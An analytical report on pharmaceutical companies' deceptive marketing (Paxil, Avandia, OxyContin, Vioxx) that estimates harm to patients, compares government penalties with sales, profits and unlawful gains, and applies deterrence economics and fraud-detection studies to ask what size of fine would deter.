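If paroxetine caused the whole difference from placebo, the number of extra cases of suicidal behaviour for every 1,000 adolescents who took it would be about 95 based on the reanalysis, 42 based on the 2001 article, and 23 based on the international trial. GSK's deception accounts for fewer cases than this, because some doctors would have prescribed the drug anyway. If honest reporting would have prevented 30 per cent of the prescriptions, the three estimates fall to roughly 29, 13 and 7. No one has measured that share, and the estimates are directly proportional to it.

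The wasted money is easier to estimate than the harm to patients. If paroxetine worked no better than placebo for depressed teenagers, almost all the money families and insurers spent on treating them with it was wasted, whether or not the drug harmed them.

The Study 329 article may still influence treatment, and a penalty calculated in 2012 could not include harm that came later. Other papers had cited the article 451 times by 2025, some approvingly, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Retraction Watch reported in April 2026 that the journal's review was still open and that a judge had dismissed a suit seeking retraction. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to test how much older trials with serious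 data problems distort current estimates.

### Avandia, where the experts disagreed

The evidence on whether Paxil helps patients became clearer as outsiders saw more data, but the evidence on whether the diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) causes heart attacks remains disputed.

In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007), Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on the drug, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 98 per cent. Many of these trials were unpublished, and Nissen found their results on a website that GSK had set up after New York sued it for hiding data on Paxil. But most of the trials were short and were not designed to study heart risks. The analysis was based on 158 heart attacks, and Nissen and Wolski had only summaries of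 the trials, not individual patients' records.

GSK had its own large trial under way, RECORD, which followed 4,447 people with diabetes for an average of five and a half years. Half added Avandia to their existing drug, and the others took a combination of two older drugs. In 2009 the investigators reported 321 patients with a cardiovascular death or hospital admission in the Avandia group and 323 in the other. Heart failure was about twice as common on Avandia, a risk doctors already knew about. For heart attacks, the best estimate was a 14 per cent increase, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20 per cent decrease to a 63 per cent increase. That range includes Nissen's 43 per cent, so RECORD did not refute his finding. Doctors and patients also knew who was taking Avandia, which could have affected how they reported events.

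The FDA severely restricted the drug in 2010, and European regulators suspended it. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined RECORD's records and reached much the same result as the original investigators. In November 2013, sixteen months after GSK's guilty plea, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), Joshua Wallach and colleagues used the records of individual patients and estimated a 17 per cent increase in heart attacks, again with a range that included no effect. They often found more heart attacks in those records than in GSK's trial summaries.

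GSK committed an offence when it left data out of its reports, whether or not the drug caused heart attacks. Companies have a duty to report because nobody yet knows how dangerous a new drug is, and the regulator needs the data to find out. Requiring proof of injury would also reward concealment, since the more data a company withheld, the harder the injury would be to prove. Uncertainty about harm is therefore a better argument for a smaller penalty than for no penalty.

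Patients go on taking a drug during delays in reporting its side effects and warning about them, and missing data can prolong those delays. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 drugs, including Avandia, and one device, all with very serious side effects. The median time from FDA approval to a doctor's first published report of the problem was 7.5 years. Where the FDA then required a boxed warning, it typically took another 7.5 years. The study covered only products already known for causing serious harm, so these delays may not be typical.

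### OxyContin and the triplicate states

For OxyContin, economists have come closer to measuring the effects of marketing because prescription rules differed between states. When Purdue launched the drug in 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the third went to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (Powell, 2025) quotes research in Purdue's files advising that OxyContin "should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

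These laws were between 14 and 57 years old in 1996, so the states had not adopted them in response to OxyContin. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used them as a natural experiment, comparing the change in overdose deaths after 1996 in the five triplicate states with the change in the rest of the country. Comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, but the result can still be wrong if something else began to affect the groups differently at about the same time.

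In the years after OxyContin's launch in 1996, its distribution was about 50 per cent lower in the triplicate states than in other states. The triplicate states had higher rates of overdose death before 1996 but lower rates soon afterwards, and deaths grew more slowly there for at least twenty years. If initial exposure to OxyContin had been as low in the other states, they would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths and 45 per cent fewer opioid deaths a year between 1996 and 2017, according to a summary in Penn LDI's *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*.

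The effect outlasted the triplicate programmes, which the five states phased out in the years after the launch. Powell, also one of the original four researchers, suggests that it lasted because Purdue's representatives kept returning to the doctors who prescribed the most until 2018, so early differences between states grew.

In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, Kaestner (2023) considers this evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug and its marketing account for some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids from 1991 to 2012. He mainly disputes a larger figure from the same study, which attributes 79 per cent of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996 to OxyContin's introduction. The 79 per cent and the 34 per cent can both be true, because the first is a share of the increase and the second is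 a share of all deaths. If a death rate rose from 5.7 to 10 per 100,000 and OxyContin caused 3.4 of those deaths, it would account for 79 per cent of the rise and 34 per cent of the total.

Kaestner's objection has some merit, since triplicate forms discouraged all strong opioids and only five states had them. But if OxyContin had played little part, it is hard to see why those states' position relative to other states would have reversed so soon after its launch. The study's larger limitation for this report is that it measures the combined effect of introducing and marketing OxyContin. The drug would also have killed people if it had been marketed honestly, though presumably fewer. So even the best causal study of opioid marketing does not show how many deaths were due to deception.

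### Vioxx, and deaths expressed in money

Harm can be compared with a penalty only if both are in the same unit. The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) can serve as an example because researchers have published an estimate of the heart disease it caused. Merck sold Vioxx in the United States from 1999 until September 2004, when the company withdrew it after a trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

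The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues published the estimate in *The Lancet* in 2005. They studied 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease, of which 27 per cent were fatal. The odds were 59 per cent higher for people taking Vioxx than for those taking Celebrex, a rival drug. To estimate the national toll, they combined the roughly 107 million US prescriptions with the higher relative risks found in randomised trials, and arrived at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases. They noted that about 44 per cent of such cases nationwide are fatal.

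This estimate assumes that ordinary patients faced the same relative risk as trial participants. One of the trials compared Vioxx with naproxen, a painkiller that Merck believed protected the heart. If it did, the comparison would exaggerate the danger of Vioxx. Graham had earlier told the US Senate that the health plan's data implied nearly 28,000 extra cases. The choice of evidence alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of up to five.

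US agencies convert deaths into money using the "value of a statistical life", which they base on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $91 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that figure for 2012 and tested its conclusions with alternatives of $5.2 million and $12.9 million.

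In November 2011 Merck agreed to pay the government $950 million over its marketing of Vioxx. It pleaded guilty only to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil part of the settlement covered allegations, which Merck did not admit, that it had misled doctors about the drug's risk to the heart. The table compares the payment with the value of the deaths. Nobody has estimated the share of deaths due to deception, so the percentages used for that share are illustrative.

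| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cases of serious heart disease | 28,000 | 88,000 | 140,000 |
| Share fatal | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Deaths from the drug | 7,560 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Value per death | $5.2 million | $9.1 million | $12.9 million |
| Harm from the drug | $39 billion | $352 billion | $795 billion |
| Share due to deception (illustrative) | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Harm from the deception | $3.9 billion | $176 billion | $795 billion |
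| Merck's $950 million as a share of that harm | 24% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The high estimate of harm from the deception is about 200 times the low one. The table leaves out non-fatal heart attacks, which would raise the totals, and the serious stomach bleeds that patients avoided by taking Vioxx instead of older painkillers, which would lower them. Many of the patients were elderly, so valuing years of life instead of lives would give smaller figures.

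The $950 million payment is smaller than the harm in every column. At $9.1 million per death, it would have covered the harm only if the deception killed no more than about 104 people, which is less than 0.3 per cent of the deaths in the middle column. Merck had also agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits. The two payments total $5.8 billion, which is more than the low estimate of the harm and about 3 per cent of the middle one.

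We can make the same calculation for OxyContin without estimating how many deaths the deception caused. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate and three executives together paid $634.5 million over the drug's misbranding, according to figures in *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*. That equals the value of about 70 lives. Nearly 500,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2019, so the harm exceeded the payment if the deception caused more than about one in 7,000 of those deaths.

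Settlements with injured patients are usually much lower than the government's valuation of the harm. Legal settlements over the 16 products that Bennett and colleagues studied totaled $38.4 billion for 753,900 people, or about $51,000 each. Many of those people survived, and the figures come largely from news reports. The makers of four of the drugs also paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, less than a twentieth of the settlement total, for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about the dangers.

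## How large penalties are next to sales and profits

Merck's and Purdue's payments look small next to the harm their drugs did, but a company's incentive to deceive depends on what it gains. Several groups of researchers have estimated penalties as a share of drug companies' sales or profits, with results from about 0.005 per cent to more than 3 per cent. The estimates vary partly because the researchers count different penalties and partly because they divide by different amounts.

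Suppose the maker of Tarvenol, the invented epilepsy drug, has $20 billion in sales and $4 billion in net profit in a year. Tarvenol accounts for $1 billion of the sales. The company misleads doctors about the drug throughout that year and later pays a $22 million penalty. It makes 80 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, so if the deception added $50 million to sales, the unlawful gain was $40 million. If it added only $10 million, the gain was $8 million.

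| The $22 million compared with | Amount | Penalty as a share | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's sales | $20 billion | 0.11% | The penalty's size relative to the whole business |
| Net profit | $4 billion | 0.55% | How easily the company can pay |
| Sales of Tarvenol | $1 billion | 2.2% | The penalty's size relative to the product |
| Unlawful gain, if the deception added $50 million of sales | $40 million | 55% | Whether the violation paid |
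| Unlawful gain, if the deception added $10 million of sales | $8 million | 275% | Whether the violation paid |

The company ends up $18 million ahead with the larger gain and $14 million behind with the smaller one. The ratios to sales and net profit are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the company would have been better off obeying the law. Comparing a penalty with net profit does show whether the company could pay it out of a single year's earnings, and a board may hardly notice a penalty that is tiny next to total sales. Researchers also use these ratios because companies publish their sales and profits but not their unlawful gains, which researchers would have to estimate.

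### Sales of the drugs involved

The unlawful gain comes out of a drug's sales, so those sales are the closest published substitute for it. Liu, Ross and colleagues (2026) used sales to study kickback cases in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025*. They searched Justice Department press releases from January 2000 to June 2025 and found 64 resolved cases in which the government had accused a drug maker of paying kickbacks. They took the penalty, the drugs and the dates of the alleged conduct from each release, then looked up the drugs' US sales for those years in the companies' annual filings.

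In the 46 cases with complete information, companies paid nearly $10.25 billion in penalties, and the drugs brought in $458.6 billion during the alleged kickbacks, according to *Drug company penalties for paying kickbacks to doctors* (Silverman, 2026). The penalties were therefore 2.2 per cent of sales. On a similar basis, GSK's payments in 2012 over its three best-known drugs came to 6.7 per cent of sales.

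Teva's payment over Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug, was one of the smaller ones relative to sales. The company agreed to pay $425 million over alleged kickbacks involving copayments, the part of a drug's price that insured patients pay themselves. That was about 1.1 per cent of Copaxone's inflation-adjusted sales of $37 billion over the ten years in question.

Some of the choices behind the 2.2 per cent figure raise it and others lower it. When a press release gave one sum for several violations, Liu and colleagues counted all of it as a kickback penalty, which makes the ratio too high. Such sums can include other kinds of penalty. For example, in August 2026, after the study's cut-off, the drug maker Veloxis settled for more than $46 million, according to Goodwin's *$46 Million Veloxis Settlement Yields Record Sunshine Penalty* (2026). The total includes a record penalty under the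 Sunshine Act, which requires companies to report their payments to doctors, and $10.04 million under an agreement that postpones criminal prosecution.

On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the kickbacks continued for the whole alleged period. If a company paid them for only two years out of five, the relevant sales were smaller and the true ratio of penalties to sales was higher. The researchers also counted only cases that the Justice Department had announced, so penalties that states obtained on their own are missing. Where a drug's sales figures were missing for some years, they used the average of the other years, which could be very inaccurate if the drug's sales were growing fast.

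Big sellers also dominate the 2.2 per cent figure, because it is total penalties divided by total sales. Nearly half of the 105 drugs with complete sales data were blockbusters, which usually means sales of more than $1 billion a year. The ratio in a typical case could be quite different.

Reshma Ramachandran, one of the researchers, told Silverman that the penalties are "a drop in the bucket" and that companies calculate that kickbacks are worth the risk. She may be right about the calculation, but the 2.2 per cent figure does not prove it. Many doctors would have prescribed these drugs without any kickback, so part of the $458.6 billion would have come from lawful sales.

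### Company revenue and net profit

Penalties look even smaller as a share of a company's total revenue. Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) examined 26 drug companies that had appeared on the Global 500 or Fortune 1000 lists of the biggest firms for at least seven years. They added up each company's inflation-adjusted state and federal penalties from 2003 to 2016 and divided the sum by the company's total revenue over the same period. Twenty-two of the 26 had paid penalties, totalling $33 billion, and eleven of those companies paid $28.8 billion of that total. But penalties exceeded 1 per cent of revenue at only four: Schering-Plough, GSK, Allergan and Wyeth.

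This ratio depends heavily on how much else a company sells. A $500 million penalty is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that sold $50 billion of products over the period and 0.1 per cent for one that sold $500 billion, even if both earned the same amount from the same deception. Allergan exceeded 1 per cent with a single penalty, while GSK had 27 penalties. The $33 billion also covers far more than marketing. The most common violations included overcharging as well as off-label promotion and kickbacks. The researchers also searched the records of the environmental and securities regulators.

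Arnold said in UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices* that the lack of penalties at four companies indicates that a large drug company can operate lawfully. The published study more cautiously leaves open the possibility that those companies may have just avoided detection.

The most widely quoted comparison with profits comes from *Thirty-one years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties*, a 2024 Public Citizen report by Abrams and Wolfe. They counted 482 settlements and judgments between drug makers and state or federal governments from 1991 to 2021, worth $62.3 billion. Unlawful promotion accounted for $22.3 billion, or 36 per cent, more than any other violation. This includes off-label promotion, playing down a drug's risks and, in the later years, fuelling the opioid epidemic. Overcharging government health programmes was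 the most frequent violation, with 210 settlements, but brought in less money than unlawful promotion.

Abrams and Wolfe call the $62.3 billion a small percentage of the $1.9 trillion in net income that 35 large drug companies earned from 2000 to 2018. The ratio is 3.3 per cent, but the two amounts do not match in several ways:

- The penalties cover 31 years and the profits 19.
- The penalties cover every drug maker that settled, while the profits are those of 35 large companies with publicly traded shares. Purdue, which was privately owned, accounts for $9.0 billion of the penalties and none of the profits.
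- The profits are in 2016 dollars, and the penalties are not adjusted for inflation.
- The penalties come from press releases, so they show what companies agreed to pay and not what governments collected.

The report's figures allow a partial correction for the difference in years. Of the $62.3 billion, companies agreed to pay $23.7 billion in 2018 or later, including $440 million in 2018. Penalties up to the end of 2018 therefore came to about $39 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of the $1.9 trillion. That total still includes penalties from the 1990s and from companies outside the 35. It also includes $3.4 billion that GSK paid in 2006 to settle with the US tax authority, according to POGO's *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*. The mismatches mostly make penalties look larger relative to profits than they were, so the group's main point still holds.

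The report also gives two totals for Pfizer, $4.7 billion in its summary and $7.8 billion in its results. The lower one is right. The report's table of companies lists $4.773 billion for Pfizer, which is consistent with its statement that Purdue, Johnson & Johnson, GSK and Pfizer together paid 48 per cent of all penalties. With $7.8 billion for Pfizer, their share would be 53 per cent.

Other studies give different totals for the same companies. In Arnold and colleagues' data, GSK paid nearly $10 billion and Pfizer almost $3 billion, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. For GSK, inflation explains part of the difference from Public Citizen's $7.9 billion. For Pfizer, how each study handles mergers probably matters more. Arnold and colleagues assign a penalty to the company that broke the law, while Abrams and Wolfe assign it to whichever company owned the offender at the time of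 the settlement. Abrams and Wolfe therefore count a $785 million settlement over conduct at Wyeth towards Pfizer's total.

How large a penalty looks also depends on the period of sales it is compared with. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over off-label promotion of four drugs, which was less than three weeks of the company's sales, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. That is less than 6 per cent of a year's sales. If the promotion had lasted four years and sales had been steady, the payment would have been less than 1.5 per cent of sales over that time.

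Fines can be tiny relative to profits where a regulator's powers are weak. Marr, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare Advantage Civil Monetary Penalties and Profits*, examined fines on private insurers that cover Medicare patients, for violations such as wrongly delaying or denying care. From 2010 to 2024 the fines totalled $35.6 million. In the years when they were fined, the insurers collected $89.6 billion more in premiums than they paid in claims, so the fines were 0.04 per cent of that margin. Fines on the largest insurers are capped at $2 million. Marr and colleagues conclude that the fines probably do not deter violations. This seems likely for denials of care, which can save an insurer a great deal, but is less clear for a badly worded explanation of benefits, which may have earned the insurer almost nothing.

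In Britain and Sweden, drug companies' own self-regulatory bodies fine members for misleading promotion. Swedish companies paid a total of €108,000 for misleading antidepressant advertisements between 1994 and 2003, or 0.009 per cent of antidepressant sales, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* puts British charges for all types of drug promotion at about 0.005 per cent of sales from 2009 to 2012. Both percentages are based on sales by the whole market, including companies that broke no rules. But all the offenders in Britain together paid an average of €765,000 a year, which could hardly have exceeded what a successful misleading campaign earned.

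### Profit from the drug and profit from the violation

Some critics compare penalties with the profit on the drug itself. *Harmful Marketing*, an article on marketing and public health, argues that nobody can know what payment would deter a company without knowing how much it made from the product. It cites an estimate that Merck made at least $2 billion from Vioxx after all penalties and settlements, and another that the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, still profited by at least $4 billion.

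If these estimates are right, selling the drugs was profitable overall, but that does not show that deceiving doctors about them was. Some patients would have taken Vioxx even if Merck had described its risks to the heart accurately, and the profit on those patients was not an unlawful gain. Merck could have finished $2 billion ahead overall and still have lost money on the deception. For example, if honest marketing would have brought in a profit of $3 billion with no penalties or lawsuits, the deception cost the company $1 billion.

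A company decides whether to break the law before it knows the result, so its expected gain matters more than its actual gain. The expected gain is also hard to observe, but the amount a company spends on a violation gives a minimum estimate. A company that pays $1 million in kickbacks presumably expects them to bring in more than $1 million of extra profit.

### How much a violation must add to sales

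Nobody has published the unlawful gain in most of these cases, but we can calculate how large it would have to be for the violation to pay. Let *f* be the penalty as a share of the drug's sales during the violation, *e* the share of those sales that the violation caused, and *m* the company's profit on each extra dollar of sales. The gain, as a share of sales, is *m* × *e*. The company comes out ahead if

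*e* > *f* ÷ *m*

With a penalty of 2.2 per cent of sales and a profit margin of 80 per cent, a violation was profitable if it caused more than 2.75 per cent of sales (2.2 ÷ 0.8). For the 46 kickback cases together, that is about $12.6 billion of the $458.6 billion in sales.

The 80 per cent margin is an assumption. A company's overall profit margin would be too low because it reflects the cost of research, factories and head offices, which the company would have paid for anyway. Selling one more packet of an existing drug mainly adds the cost of making and distributing it, plus any royalties. The table shows the break-even point at other margins, for both the average penalty in the kickback cases and Teva's penalty over Copaxone.

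| Profit on each extra dollar of sales | Break-even with a penalty of 2.2% of sales | Break-even with Copaxone's 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 60 cents | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 70 cents | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 80 cents | 2.75% | 1.4% |
| 90 cents | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Even with a margin of only 50 per cent, a violation that raised sales by 5 per cent would have earned enough to cover the average penalty.

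The kickbacks also cost money. If the company spent 1 per cent of the drug's sales on them, it had to recover 3.2 per cent in all, which raises the break-even point at an 80 per cent margin from 2.75 to 4 per cent. Delay helps the company. Liu and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years between the alleged misconduct and the settlement. At 5 per cent interest, a company could have covered a penalty of 2.2 per cent of sales by setting aside about 1.8 per cent at the start, which lowers the break-even point from 2.75 to 2.3 per cent.

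Lawsuits by patients can matter far more than either adjustment. Merck's $4.85 billion settlement with Vioxx patients was about five times its payment to the government. If private settlements of that relative size were added to a penalty of 2.2 per cent of sales, the company would pay about 13 per cent of sales in all, and the break-even point would be about 17 per cent. Kickbacks for a drug that injures nobody seldom lead to such claims. Counting only government penalties therefore understates what companies pay over dangerous drugs much more than over drugs that are merely overprescribed.

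Companies also lose sales when the truth comes out. Bennett and colleagues report that annual sales of eleven drugs and one device with very serious side effects fell from $29.1 billion to $4.9 billion after FDA advisory committees considered them. But much of that loss should not count as a cost of deception, because an honest company would have lost many of those sales earlier.

These break-even points apply only if the company is certain to be caught. If it has a fair chance of avoiding detection, a smaller increase in sales can make the violation profitable.

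### How much payments raise prescribing

It is difficult to establish whether kickbacks typically raise sales by more than the break-even point of 2.75 per cent. The vendor IntuitionLabs cites a 2018 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that linked opioid-related payments from drug companies to a 9.3 per cent increase in doctors' later opioid prescribing. That is well above 2.75 per cent, but it applies only to doctors who received payments. If payments raised those doctors' prescribing of a drug by 9.3 per cent and had no effect on other doctors, total sales would pass the break-even point only if the paid doctors would otherwise have written at least 30 per cent of the prescriptions. A company could easily reach that share for a specialist drug that a few hundred doctors prescribe, but for a common drug it would have to pay a great many doctors.

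The 9.3 per cent figure might be too high or too low for this purpose. Companies tend to pay doctors who already prescribe a lot, as whistleblowers described in many of the complaints Kesselheim and colleagues read, so the payments may not explain all of the link. Most payments to doctors are lawful and small. Between 2013 and 2022 the median total per paid doctor was $48, according to The Hospitalist, and a kickback of tens of thousands of dollars might have a much stronger effect than a few free lunches. The figure also covers all opioids, but a company that pays a doctor wants more prescriptions for its own product, and those could rise by far more than 9.3 per cent even if the doctor's total opioid prescriptions did not.

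Further studies have not settled the matter. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a systematic review, covers ten American studies of payments and prescribing for pain. They include about 1.9 million prescriber records, but many prescribers appear in several studies. Six of the ten cover 2014 to 2016, and the studies draw on shared national databases. If companies' choice of whom to pay distorts the results of one study, it probably distorts the others in the same way.

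A change in the law in 2021 provided a better comparison, although it measures the effect of making payments public rather than the effect of the payments themselves. The Sunshine Act's reporting rules already covered payments to physicians, and that year they were extended to other prescribers, such as nurse practitioners. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* reports that the generic share of these clinicians' Medicare prescriptions then rose by 0.23 percentage points more than the share for physicians. About 13 per cent of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions were for non-generic drugs, so the change amounts to a fall of about 1.8 per cent in those prescriptions. The effect of the payments themselves would be larger if companies went on paying much as before.

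Purdue's kickback to Practice Fusion is one of the few cases in which the extra prescriptions were counted. According to Prictor, Purdue's marketing staff helped design an alert in Practice Fusion's software. Each extra prescription cost Purdue at most $50, although some may have been for competitors' drugs.

No comparable estimate exists for deceptive claims, which might well add more to sales than kickbacks do for the same money. A company has to pay each doctor a separate kickback, but a single misleading article about a trial can reach every doctor who might prescribe the drug, and its cost doesn't rise with the number who believe it.

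## What size of fine would deter

The break-even point of 2.75 per cent of sales in the kickback cases assumes that the company is certain to pay, but a company considering breaking the law doesn't know whether anyone will find out. If it has only a one-in-three chance of paying, the break-even point drops to about 0.9 per cent.

Economists work backward from this calculation to find the penalty that would make a violation unprofitable on average. The formula is simple but hard to apply, because nobody knows how often companies get away with deception and because the people who decide to deceive may not be the ones who pay.

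### From the gain to the fine

Let *G* be the unlawful gain and *F* everything the company has to pay if the authorities catch it. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the violation and that a penalty follows. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*. A company that weighs only money, and neither likes nor fears risk, will obey the law if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the fine that deters:

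*F* > *G* ÷ *p*

The factor 1 ÷ *p* is the economic multiplier. US sentencing rules also use a multiplier, but it depends on how culpable the company was, not on how likely it was to escape.

Suppose the maker of Tarvenol, the invented epilepsy drug, can gain $1 billion by misreporting a trial and has a one-in-three chance of having to pay for it. A $1 billion penalty would take back the gain only one time in three, so the company would still keep $667 million on average. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion. Payments to patients who sue count toward that total, so if they would come to $1.2 billion, public penalties would only have to exceed $1.8 billion.

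Delay raises the figure, because the company can use the money in the meantime. If *r* is the yearly return it can earn and *t* the number of years before it pays, the condition becomes

*F* > *G* × (1 + *r*)^*t* ÷ *p*

A delay of 3.8 years, the median in the kickback cases, raises the Tarvenol penalty from $3 billion to about $4.3 billion at a 10 per cent return, or to $3.6 billion at 5 per cent. GSK paid the penalty for its Paxil promotion about eleven and a half years after the midpoint of the campaign. A delay that long would raise the $3 billion to about $9 billion at a 10 per cent return.

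The idea that less certain punishments should be more severe goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave it the mathematical form that economists use today. Becker pointed out that Bentham's rule holds only if the probability of detection is fixed. A government that can change both the probability of detection and the fine should usually respond to a more harmful offence by increasing both.

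If only the expected penalty matters, as the formula assumes, a government could save on investigators and courts by catching very few offenders and fining them enormous sums. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. A higher fine would then lower the chance of conviction, and the expected penalty might hardly change.

### Gain or harm

The same reasoning gives a second formula, with the harm *H* in place of the gain:

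*F* = *H* ÷ *p*

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the Tarvenol deception did $5 billion of harm and had a one-in-three chance of being detected, the harm-based fine would be $15 billion, five times the gain-based fine.

A harm-based fine makes the company pay, on average, for the damage it does, but leaves it free to go ahead if it gains more than that. This makes sense for a factory whose goods are worth more than the damage from its smoke. A gain-based fine aims to stop the conduct altogether by removing the profit. Becker's analysis supports that aim where an offence always does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing, because the best number of such offences is then zero. Where catching offenders is expensive, Becker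 would have them pay for that as well as for the harm.

Deceptive drug marketing nearly always does more harm than the company gains from it. In the earlier example, deception led to 700 useless Tarvenol prescriptions, which cost payers $140,000. At an 80 per cent margin the company gained $112,000, so the harm exceeded the gain even without counting injuries. An exception is deception that moves patients from a rival's equally good drug at the same price. The company takes its rival's profit by lying, but patients and payers lose nothing, so a fine based on their losses would be zero. A fine based on the company's gain is the better choice in that case.

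If courts could measure gain and harm exactly, a fine based on either would deter most deliberate deception. Courts can't, and Polinsky and Shavell show in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993) that mistakes about the gain are more dangerous than mistakes about the harm. If a violation earns $1,000 and the court fines the violator $950 because it underestimated the gain, the violator still makes $50 and has reason to go ahead, whether the victims lose $2,000 or $200,000. A fine based on a $200,000 loss would still deter the violation even if the court underestimated the loss by a wide margin.

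They also calculated total welfare for a million people whose gains and harms varied independently between $1 and $100. Total welfare was the total gain minus the total harm from the acts people chose to commit. Courts could be wrong by at most $1 about the gain but by as much as $25 about the harm. Even so, total welfare fell 35 per cent below the ideal with gain-based fines and only 4 per cent with harm-based ones.

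The argument for basing fines on harm is strongest when the harm is many times the gain, as it may have been for Vioxx. If Merck made $2 billion from the drug after paying about $5.8 billion to patients and the government, its profit before those payments was roughly $8 billion. The middle estimate of the harm from the deception was $176 billion, so a court could have underestimated the harm twentyfold and still set a fine larger than Merck's profit on Vioxx. But the low estimate was $3.9 billion, about half the profit, so a fine based on harm might not have deterred Merck. For Avandia, the data on heart attacks are compatible with no effect, so a court might have found no injury to base a fine on.

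Polinsky and Shavell suggest, as a compromise, a fine equal to the gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely mistakes. This seems the more practical rule for drug marketing. If a court's estimates are rarely less than half the true gain, doubling the estimate before dividing by *p* would deter in nearly every case, and the court would not have to put a value on deaths whose cause is disputed.

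### How much fraud goes undetected

Nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden, but an event that exposes some of them can show roughly how many there were. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and the new auditors, journalists and investors all had reason to examine those clients' books with unusual care.

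The researchers compared 353 large US companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny of those clients exposed all their fraud. If 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, compared with 2 per cent of the other companies, normal scrutiny must have been missing two frauds out of three.

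| Measure of misconduct | Share that normal scrutiny detects |
|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the US securities regulator | 52% |
| Best estimate, from auditor-exposed fraud and restatements | 33% (95% confidence interval 24–45%) |

Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption with eight measures of past or likely misconduct, and Andersen's clients did not look worse than other companies on any of them between 1998 and 2000. They could not test the second assumption, which is surely too strong. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the hidden frauds, the true detection rate would be 27 per cent instead of 33, so the estimate is an upper bound. From 2004 to 2006 the two groups had similar rates of newly discovered fraud, which suggests that the scrutiny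 had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

However, the one-third figure is about accounting. It comes from 168 restatements and only 21 auditor-exposed frauds, and a restatement is not always a fraud. Drug companies made up less than 3 per cent of each group of clients. An auditor checking a drug company's revenue has no particular reason to notice that its representatives told psychiatrists a failed trial had succeeded.

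The False Claims Act pays insiders to report this kind of fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblower suits are common, and 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblowers in the sample whose suits under the Act succeeded received an average of $46.7 million.

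The 41 per cent is a share of the frauds that came to light, so it doesn't directly measure how many stayed hidden, but it allows a rough estimate of how much rewards increase detection. Suppose that without rewards 100 healthcare frauds would come to light, 14 through employees and 86 in other ways. If rewards lead more employees to report and the other 86 frauds still come to light, the total must reach about 146 for employees to account for 41 per cent. Rewards would then raise the number of detected frauds by about 46 per cent, which would lift a detection rate of one-third to about 49 per cent. The increase would be smaller if some employees reported frauds that someone else would have exposed anyway.

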